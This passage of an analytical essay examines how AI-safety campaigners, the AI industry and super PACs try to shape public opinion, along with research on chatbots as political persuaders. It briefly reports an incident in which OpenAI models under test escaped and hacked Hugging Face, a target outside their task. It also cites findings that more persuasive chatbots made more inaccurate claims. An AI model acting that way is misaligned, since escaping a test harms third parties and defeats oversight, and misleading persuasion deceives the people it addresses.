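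For August, Engagious replaced the three bosses with a simple account of the attack on Hugging Face, and reports that this account had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. They started mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and no longer saw warnings of future dangers as scaremongering.

This is suggestive, but focus groups are small, and participants weren't randomly assigned to a script. Engagious had also made other changes. The August script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it dropped the claim that AI is making people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think it was true of themselves. Participants also hear each other's reactions, so one horrified person can influence the whole group.

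The groups can't show that the order of topics mattered either. Engagious expected from the start that a speaker who began with current problems would gain enough credibility to bring up catastrophe, but it reports no comparison with a script that began with catastrophe. A randomised trial could settle this cheaply by giving half the participants the Hugging Face story first and the other half jobs first.

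Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which did badly. Participants didn't believe its promises about health, longevity, food and the economy, and they rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Curing diseases is one of the most popular hopes people have for AI, so they seem to want this benefit but doubt promises that AI will deliver it. However, Engagious itself thought the script's arguments were weak, and the industry's own advertisements may do better.

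### What one incident can prove

The participants' reaction to the Hugging Face story was partly reasonable. Anyone who had thought an AI could break out of a test and attack a company only in fiction was wrong and should change their mind. The sceptical forecasters who spent eight weeks arguing about AI risk also said a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory. But one escape is much weaker evidence of how often this will happen, and it doesn't show that an AI could kill everyone.

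An honest account would therefore include the less frightening details. OpenAI was testing whether the models could exploit vulnerable software, so it had asked them to hack, though not that target. Booth describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited, and notes that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. A campaigner can explain all of this in half a minute, and the story is still alarming.

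Incidents also don't automatically change national opinion. Almost the same share of Americans said AI was moving too fast in AP-NORC's September poll, after the escape, as in Pew's February poll. Because different organisations ran the two polls, comparing them could miss a modest shift, but there is no sign of a big one. That isn't surprising if most people were as unaware of the incident as Engagious's participants.

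Some incidents attract public attention on their own. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the international summit at Bletchley Park, then rose with the coverage of Adam Raine's death. They concede that search figures are volatile, and the rise might not have lasted. But it suggests that one death people could imagine in their own family raised interest in regulation more than years of warnings from scientists had.

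### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In experiments with news headlines, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Critics often say it does, and if they were right, campaigners would have another reason to avoid the subject. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

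The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Size of the impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

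Only the −0.42 supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if there were no real effects. After they corrected for this, the −0.42 just missed the threshold, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. The +0.18 stayed significant after the correction, so if anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause present harms too.

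The third experiment may also help explain why extinction messages mobilise so few people. Participants thought existential risks much less likely than present harms, but rated the impact of both about equally high. This suggests that disbelief is a bigger obstacle than fear of death, which would explain why a real incident made such a difference in the Engagious groups. But extinction should score far above misinformation for impact, so some participants may not have taken the question literally.

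These experiments measured individuals' opinions a few minutes after reading. Extinction could still crowd out other subjects among politicians, who have limited time, and research funders, who have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes this point, noting that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

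Hoes and Gilardi's hypothesis also covers only whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. Campaigners who lead with jobs need to know about the reverse effect, whether hearing about jobs makes people more willing to listen to a warning about superintelligence or leaves them thinking jobs are the whole problem.

### When it is honest to start with jobs

In a note to readers in the AI safety community, Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that "we were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". This means they are advising campaigners to persuade the public with reasons other than the one that persuaded the campaigners themselves.

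Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur who wants faster AI development, objects to this kind of message testing. In his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He worries about organisations "surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". He had in mind a large British study, apparently Social Change Lab's, which found that messages about warfare and the environment were better received than messages about extinction, and that messages about jobs and children motivated people to act.

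Testing a message doesn't make it dishonest. A hospital might test several leaflets to see which one patients understand, and someone can sincerely worry about both unemployment and extinction. Ng himself says that job losses and children's welfare deserve serious attention. But he is right that the most persuasive message may be false or exaggerated, a danger the 2022 arguments competition also faced. He thinks, for example, that the public has a far worse view of data centres' environmental impact than the facts justify, and that some companies blame AI for layoffs caused by overhiring during the pandemic. Campaigners who lead with jobs should be ready to say how many jobs AI has taken.

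Some of the advice in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* fails this standard. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so hearing about Adam Raine's death may lead them to overestimate how common such deaths are. They still recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". Campaigners can legitimately tell Raine's story, because it happened and people should know about it, but relying on the audience to overestimate the danger is manipulation, because it exploits a known error in judgement that the campaigner chooses not to correct. Campaigners could fix this by adding a sentence about how rare such cases are, or about how little anyone knows about how often they happen.

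Engagious's script orders its topics fairly. It starts with the familiar, as most teachers do when explaining something difficult. Listeners hear about jobs, then the escape, then the possibility that AI becomes a threat to humanity, before the speaker asks for their support. The order may still make them more receptive, but they know what the campaign fears when they decide.

Suppose instead that a campaigner privately thinks job losses are trivial next to extinction. She collects signatures on a petition about jobs, then shows them to a senator as evidence of support for banning superintelligence. Everything on the petition may be true, but she has concealed her main reason for it and used people's names for a purpose they never considered. This is deceptive by the Gricean standard that commenters applied to Leahy and Alfour's essay, because signers expect a petition to state its purpose.

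Many real campaigns fall between these two. A law requiring companies to test chatbots before release might protect children now and catch a dangerous model later. A parent who supports it for the children's sake gets what she was promised, so a campaigner who doesn't mention extinction does her little harm. Leaving out that reason matters more when only it could justify the policy's drawbacks. A halt to self-improving AI might delay cures for diseases, and people asked to accept that delay should be told that the halt is meant to prevent human extinction.

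Safe to Say, a service that tests wording for AI policy campaigners, recommends "standards" over "regulation" because "regulation" makes conservatives think of government control. It tests messages on 17 simulated audiences before real audiences see them. Choosing the friendlier word is ordinary rhetoric as long as the campaigner also describes the policy, but it becomes misleading if "standards" makes people picture a voluntary code when the bill contains fines.

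Campaigners who fear extinction can say so and leave other arguments to the people who believe in them. A trade union can talk about jobs and a parents' group about chatbots, and all of them can support the same bill. This avoids much of the difficulty, because nobody has to present a secondary worry as their main one.

### Does support carry over to superintelligence?

Trippenbach and colleagues hope anger about everyday harms will lead to broader laws. Outrage over chatbots and suicide, for instance, could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which could also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment". They also warn that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving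 regulators any new ability to deal with the most powerful systems.

Campaigners may be able to win support for moderate safety rules without making people much more worried about catastrophe. In the July groups, Engagious found that people supported all six of the policies it tested whether or not they had that worry. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", and some conservative men feared that China wouldn't restrain itself, though most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, found that voters preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Institute for Family Studies' *Americans want the White House to safety test AI* reports that Trump and Harris voters supported safety testing equally, both for national security and for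 the well-being of families.

None of this tests support for a ban on superintelligence or a halt to self-improving AI. Worry about jobs may not even increase support for policies about jobs. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried, but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. But in the Georgia State experiment, an article on AI's everyday risks slightly raised support for federal regulation. A single message about everyday worries can therefore affect what people think about regulation in general, but probably not by much.

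The remedies also differ. A government could answer fears about jobs with retraining, unemployment pay or a tax on AI companies, and fears about children with age checks. Companies could accept all of these and still build self-improving AI as fast as before. Even compulsory testing before release might miss the main danger, because an AI that does research on its successors works inside the company and could become dangerous without being released. Campaigners who want rules for internal use will at some point have to explain this danger separately from the risks to jobs and children.

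Researchers could test whether campaigners should lead with jobs by randomly assigning people to a message about jobs, a message about extinction, both in either order, or neither. They would then ask everyone whether they support a halt to self-improving AI and whether they support milder rules, and ask again a month later. If the jobs message raised support only for retraining, campaigners would be winning people over to a different cause from their own.

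## The AI industry's advertising and election spending

AI companies were buying advertisements about new jobs while safety campaigners were testing messages about job losses. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft spent $382.8 million on television commercials for AI in 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Fortune favors the lobbyists*. Investors and executives also put more than $100 million into a group that set out to elect an industry-friendly Congress in November 2026.

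### What the industry promises

Company heads have made the fullest case for transformative AI in essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would get rich quickly enough to consider policies that had never been possible. He also wrote openly about AI self-improvement, calling researchers' use of AI to speed up their own work a "larval version" of it.

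The industry's political spokesmen talk more about national strength. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes Josh Vlasto of the super PAC Leading the Future, who said AI had "unbelievable opportunities to create jobs, improve health care outcomes, improve education" and then asked whether people would rather have the United States or China in control of the change.

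Some of the industry's commercials have vague messages. *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly* (Wilkins, 2026), a hostile account, describes a 60-second Meta spot with the message that the "future is for everyone" and an Anthropic spot about finding "hope in hard questions". At the 2026 Super Bowl, Anthropic promised that its chatbot Claude wouldn't carry advertising. Meta spent $6 million on television spots about the jobs that data centres create.

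Judging by Wilkins's and Tech Brew's descriptions, the companies don't ask viewers to support self-improving AI in any of these commercials. Altman discusses it in an essay that few voters will read, while the companies show a mass audience a gentler message, much as Yudkowsky planned to do in 1999. The commercials may still sell products or make people like Meta more. But people can like a product without trusting its makers to do as they please, as the heaviest AI users in Anthropic's survey showed.

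Axios reported in May 2026 that Leading the Future hopes wider use of AI will itself weaken what the group calls "AI-doomer" sentiment. Pew's figures on chatbot use and concern about AI do not support this so far.

The bigger problem may be that people doubt anything the companies say in AI's favour. Amodei wrote in his essay that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise it. Engagious's focus groups support his concern, since they disbelieved a script full of similar promises.

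In *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz*, Branch (2026) argues that the companies earned this mistrust. Branch, who works for the campaign group Public Citizen, points to two decades of harmful social media and to AI models trained on people's work without permission. He says no fellowship, academy or advertising campaign can repair the damage. He also rejects the deficit model, the idea that people resist AI because they don't understand it. His history explains the mistrust well enough, but his claim that such efforts can't repair it is a prediction. Meta could test this with its new academy for training data-centre builders by opening it first in towns chosen at random and comparing opinion there with opinion in towns still waiting for it.

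### Two networks of political money

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024 to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones. Vlasto speaks for both groups. A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later. The table draws on *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

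| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic, through a related nonprofit; Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Arm that backs Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
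| Arm that backs Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Anthropic's first reported gift to the nonprofit Public First Action was $20 million, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. Sledge notes that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The gift may still free other donors' money for campaigning.

AI developers therefore paid for both sides of this contest. The two networks mostly disagreed about how strictly the government should regulate the developers, and neither campaigned for a halt to self-improving AI.

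Groups that wanted stricter AI rules outspent the industry's side in the election. Gage, using a tracker of official filings, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November. Of that, $44.4 million came from groups that favoured stricter rules, including some with no link to Public First, and $27.9 million came from the industry's side. Stan cites a different tracker that puts the total at $79 million.

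Some of Leading the Future's money is hard to trace. The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

### Build American AI

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which tries to change opinion about AI itself and doesn't have to name its donors. When the nonprofit launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that it would spend at least $10 million on advertising within months. The network's heads promised to highlight AI's opportunities and challenge "misinformation" from ideological groups. The super PAC and the nonprofit together planned to spend $140 million during the 2026 campaign.

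According to Weigel, the nonprofit argued in one of its first commercials, a 30-second spot for policymakers, that lawmakers could protect children, jobs and intellectual property by passing AI standards that let American companies win. Safety campaigners had found that jobs and children were their best subjects, and the industry used both to argue for a law it wanted.

Build American AI also promotes a list of more than 500,000 supporters. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that the group had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to gather it, or about a dollar a name. The group can ask the people on the list to write to their representatives. But the list isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind, because an advertiser with a large enough budget can find half a million people who already like AI, even in a country where most people are worried about it.

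The group later turned to data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that AI companies need. It had about $50 million when its campaign began in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The message was that America should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. Build American AI praised Governor Greg Abbott of Texas for making companies pay for what they consume.

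People who expect a data centre to raise their electricity bills may be right, and a commercial can't prevent the increase. A company that pays the extra cost removes their reason to object, which might work better than advertising and would be more honest than denying the problem. Microsoft and Google have both said they are willing to pay more to cover the higher bills their data centres cause.

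### Election advertisements that leave out AI

In the first primaries of 2026, neither super PAC network's own advertisements mentioned AI, according to NBC News Clone's *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, an adapted copy of an NBC News report.

Think Big praised two former members of Congress in Illinois for, among other things, voting for the Affordable Care Act, a 2010 health insurance law. American Mission paid for ordinary biographical spots about Republicans in Texas and North Carolina. Public First's network spent more than $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a Democrat in North Carolina, and presented her as fighting Donald Trump and immigration raids. The advertisement did not mention the dispute under way in her district over a proposed data centre.

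Groups that campaign about Israel, cryptocurrency or the environment have long used whatever subject will get their preferred candidates elected to Congress, and the AI groups do the same. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, said that AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind, and that worries about the cost of living and corruption are inseparable from it. Leading the Future's spokesman said the debate over AI was still at an early stage.

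An advertisement about immigration can change who wins an election, and so how Congress votes on AI. It may also lead other politicians to avoid the subject of AI if they fear a sponsor will spend millions against them. But it gives viewers no information about AI, so it has no obvious way to change what they expect from AI, whether they approve of it or which rules they want. Such advertisements could therefore succeed without changing the results of polls about AI.

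If voters choose a candidate because of what they heard about immigration raids, neither she nor her sponsor can honestly claim that those voters endorsed her position on AI. This applies equally to Public First and Leading the Future. Voters also had little chance of guessing the sponsor's purpose, because names such as "Think Big" and "Defending Our Values" don't suggest a connection to AI.

An opponent can still draw voters' attention to AI by making an issue of who is paying. Foushee's challenger, Nida Allam, attacked her because an AI-linked group was spending on her behalf, and a progressive group that supported Allam made an advertisement about the spending.

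### Alex Bores

The most expensive example was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that sets safety requirements for AI developers. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, when he was well behind the leaders in a crowded field. Weigel judged that the attack helped Bores by making him the first enemy of a $100 million campaign.

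Bores once worked for Palantir, a data company that does business with the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Think Big told Democratic voters that his company worked for ICE. Bores said he left because he objected to that work. Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale had himself donated to Leading the Future, and Public First's network responded that right-wing billionaires were trying to buy the seat.

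By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which is 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future kept its target, Bores, out of Congress, but it didn't keep out his position on AI. It's hard to say more than that. Bores rose from the middle of the field to second place, which fits Weigel's view that the attack helped him, but Public First's $15 million would explain it just as well. We also don't know how he would have done if neither network had spent money on the race. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He has an interest in seeing it that way, but the attention he got from the first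 attack makes it plausible.

After this race, the industry's side became more cautious. Sledge calculated that, up to late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, wrote that even the industry's biggest tycoons were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that Leading the Future had reported no new donations in the third quarter. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

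### Did opposition to data centres rise because the campaign failed?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in spring 2026 to 61% by late summer. In November, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. Any money spent on advertisements in favour of data centres may therefore have been wasted.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a before-and-after comparison can't show how opinion would have changed without the advertisements. Opposition rose by 12 points, which is equally consistent with the advertising having reduced it or increased it. If higher electricity bills, news reports and the election campaign would have raised opposition by 16 points on their own, the advertising lowered it by four, which would be a good result. If everything else would have raised it by only nine points, the advertising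 raised it by another three.

The comparison is even less reliable because Build American AI started its data-centre campaign in response to an existing backlash. Advertisers tend to spend most where they face the most opposition, so spending and opposition will often rise together even if the advertisements work.

The campaign was also too small to show up in a national poll. Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin have about 6% of the country's population, so even if advertising there had cut opposition by ten points, an enormous effect, the national figure would have dropped by only 0.6 of a point. The ballot measures also aren't a fair sample of the country, because they tend to come up where a data centre is already controversial.

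None of this suggests that the campaign succeeded. An advertiser could test that by pairing similar television markets, randomly choosing one in each pair to get the commercials, and surveying both. The survey should ask separately whether people expect a data centre to raise their bills and whether they would accept one nearby, since a commercial might change their expectations about bills without changing their willingness to accept a data centre, which is what matters to a builder.

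### What the midterms can tell us

Democrats won both houses of Congress in a landslide. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, says that many factors appear to have driven the results but that AI stood out as a newly prominent issue. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

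Observers disagree about how much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written for Transformer the morning after the vote, says that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Two days later, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) added that AI was probably linked to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and the feeling that government serves the wealthy.

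In one poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is weaker support for Chow than it sounds. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more people cited other factors, including corruption and the cost of living. Voters could evidently name several major factors, and mentioning AI in a question makes people think of it. A better test would compare the swing to the Democrats in places where a company had proposed a data centre with the swing in otherwise similar places where none had.

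The super PACs' win rates are even less informative, because they include many races that the favoured candidate was already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) breaks down the results for Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its success rate was 91% overall but 56% in the competitive races, not much better than chance. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Its big expense in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

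The winners' record warrants the same scepticism. Gage reports that two groups hostile to the industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, together opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. If each race had been a coin toss, all 11 would lose about once in 2,000 tries. If each candidate already had a 90% chance of losing, all 11 would lose nearly a third of the time, and more often still in a landslide that moved many races in the same direction. Stan also cites *Fortune*'s count of the closest races, in which most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost. A candidate's party therefore seems to have mattered far more than which side of the AI dispute paid for the advertisements.

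The election may still have changed how much politicians fear the industry. White argues that crypto PACs get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of their dominance. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry's money after its defeat in South Carolina, and thinks a tough AI law is now much more likely, though President Trump would have to sign it. If he is right, the industry's failed spending has made regulation more likely by changing how politicians see the industry, even if the public's view of AI hasn't changed.

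### Why do executives warn about their own products?

Some of the industry's worst publicity came from its own leaders. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's statement about the risk of extinction. People have variously explained such warnings as marketing, a mistake that hurt the industry, or candour.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the AI industry's warnings about existential risk are a strategy. When scientists linked smoking to disease, tobacco companies stalled by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives found a better method, talking about an imaginary future danger so that politicians neglect real present ones. In early 2023, the European Union was negotiating its AI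 Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. By September, the President of the European Commission was repeating the extinction warning and praising the companies' voluntary rules. He adds that executives such as Elon Musk called for a pause in March 2023 and then carried on building AI.

The failure to pause is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it seems, because a company head might sincerely want everyone to stop and still think that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful. He would call for a general pause and keep building until he got one, as a hypocrite would. Kayser-Bril also says that no other industry has exaggerated its own dangers in this way, and that even nuclear companies played theirs down. He takes this as a sign of cunning, but it could equally be a sign that frightening people is usually bad for business, in which case executives would need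 some other reason to do it.

Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* takes roughly that view, arguing that AI's founders told people their product could replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed it. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen similarly told Sledge that the companies underestimated how much people despise systems that may "automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

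The idea of a self-inflicted wound concerns the effect of the warnings, while marketing and candour are explanations of why executives gave them. A sincere warning can still damage the company. To measure the damage, a researcher could randomly assign people to read a warning from an executive, the same warning from an independent scientist, or neither, and then ask whether they would use the company's products and which laws they support. If the warnings work as marketing to the public, readers should be more impressed by the product or less interested in regulating present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that warnings distract people from present harms, but they tested the public, and Kayser-Bril's argument is mostly about politicians.

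Motive needs other evidence:

| Evidence | If the warnings are marketing | If executives mean them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When they began | Once there was a product to sell or a law to avoid | Possibly years earlier |
| Private emails and forecasts | Little sign of worry | The same worries as in public |
| Audience | Mostly politicians and journalists | Investors, recruits and customers too |
| Lobbying | Against rules that would cost their own company | For such rules, even when rivals would benefit |

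The timing suggests that Altman, at least, was sincere. Capital Brief quotes him saying in 2015 that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", seven years before ChatGPT and when there was no AI Act to weaken. He may have been half joking, since he added that there would be great companies in the meantime, but he can't have been responding to European regulators.

The industry's record on lobbying is worse. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says that companies spent 2023 insisting they favoured regulation, and calls their promises fickle. In 2025, Tech Brew reports, OpenAI asked for national rules that would rely heavily on voluntary reporting and override tougher state laws. OpenAI's president then became one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future. Pushing for weaker rules is an odd way to treat a technology that might end the world,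 though people can disagree about which rules would help.

Anthropic has paid for the side that wants stronger safeguards, which fits its warnings better. This doesn't prove that it believes those warnings, because strict rules can also protect a rich company from smaller rivals. A company would give stronger evidence by campaigning for a rule under which it stood to lose more than its competitors.

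The marketing theory is poor at explaining where the warnings came from but better at explaining how some companies have used them since. Executives also differ, so a single explanation need not fit them all.

Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that discussing an executive's opinions and character helps AI companies by distracting people from how to regulate them. She has a point about policy, since lawmakers can ask independent experts about the danger regardless of what Altman feels. But for voters who hear about AI mostly from the people selling it, the weight they should give a warning depends partly on whether the speaker believes it.

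Private documents would be the best evidence, because companies don't write internal forecasts to impress the public. WilmerHale advises AI companies to check how they retain documents and to prepare for inquiries from the new Congress in early 2027.

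## AI systems as persuaders

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, which gives AI companies a more direct way to reach the public than advertising. Chatbots also seem to persuade better than commercials do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

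Chatbots are also useful for studying persuasion in general. It's hard to get a human canvasser to make the same argument with fewer facts or less warmth, but a researcher can change one line of a chatbot's instructions and leave the rest unchanged.

### Which ingredients work

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points, and the table shows how much different factors added.

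| Ingredient | Extra effect, in points |
| --- | --- |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies: freely available models | 2.3 |
| The same method: leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
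| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. A campaign on either side of the AI debate could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot without an AI company's help.

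Tailoring messages to the individual helped surprisingly little, given how often people worry about it. Even knowing a person's age, politics and reasons for their view made the model less than one point more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were hardly more persuasive than a single generic one. It found little benefit from conversation either, which conflicts with the *Science* result, though the *Science* study was much larger.

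The researchers also compared eight argument strategies. Asking the model for facts and evidence worked best. Simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could worked better than two techniques from psychology, moral reframing and deep canvassing. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's experiences. Humans may use these techniques better than chatbots do. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

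Here, the method that looked most like education persuaded people more than the psychological techniques did. This weakens the case made by people who defended the "dark arts" on LessWrong, because they assumed that reasoned argument was less persuasive.

### Persuasive facts and true facts

Claims that seemed to educate people were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims with an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

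The most persuasive combination of ingredients moved opinion by 15.9 points. It made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average version made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up than when they asked it for facts, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model producing many claims runs short of accurate ones and includes inaccurate ones as well.

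This offers honest campaigners some comfort, since true claims seem to persuade about as well as false ones. Selecting for persuasiveness alone is still risky. Critics of the 2022 arguments competition feared that picking the most convincing entries would also pick hidden errors. The method of choosing between draft replies automated much the same kind of selection, and in the freely available models it reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The drop was small, but it occurred without anyone asking the models to mislead.

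A rule against false claims can help when the conclusion is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that a chatbot could talk people into conspiracy theories, but was far less effective when told to give only accurate information. Such a rule would help less in an argument about self-improving AI, because both sides have plenty of facts to cite. A chatbot could quote only the good or only the bad half of an economic forecast without breaking the rule. Many of the most important claims are also predictions, such as when AI will cure a disease or whether it will escape control, and fact-checkers can't settle them yet.

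### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000.

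| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it to human speed and limited its messages to human length. Normally, the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The restrictions cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, so its advantage probably came from the amount it could say. A speaker in a live debate, where both sides get equal time, might be at less of a disadvantage.

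Participants were poor at noticing when their partner was wrong. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Feeling that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Campaigners therefore can't treat an audience's sense of having learned something as proof that it has.

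The researchers also let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Donations are stronger evidence than the willingness to act that campaigners have measured in their message tests, although giving away a small bonus is much easier than joining a protest.

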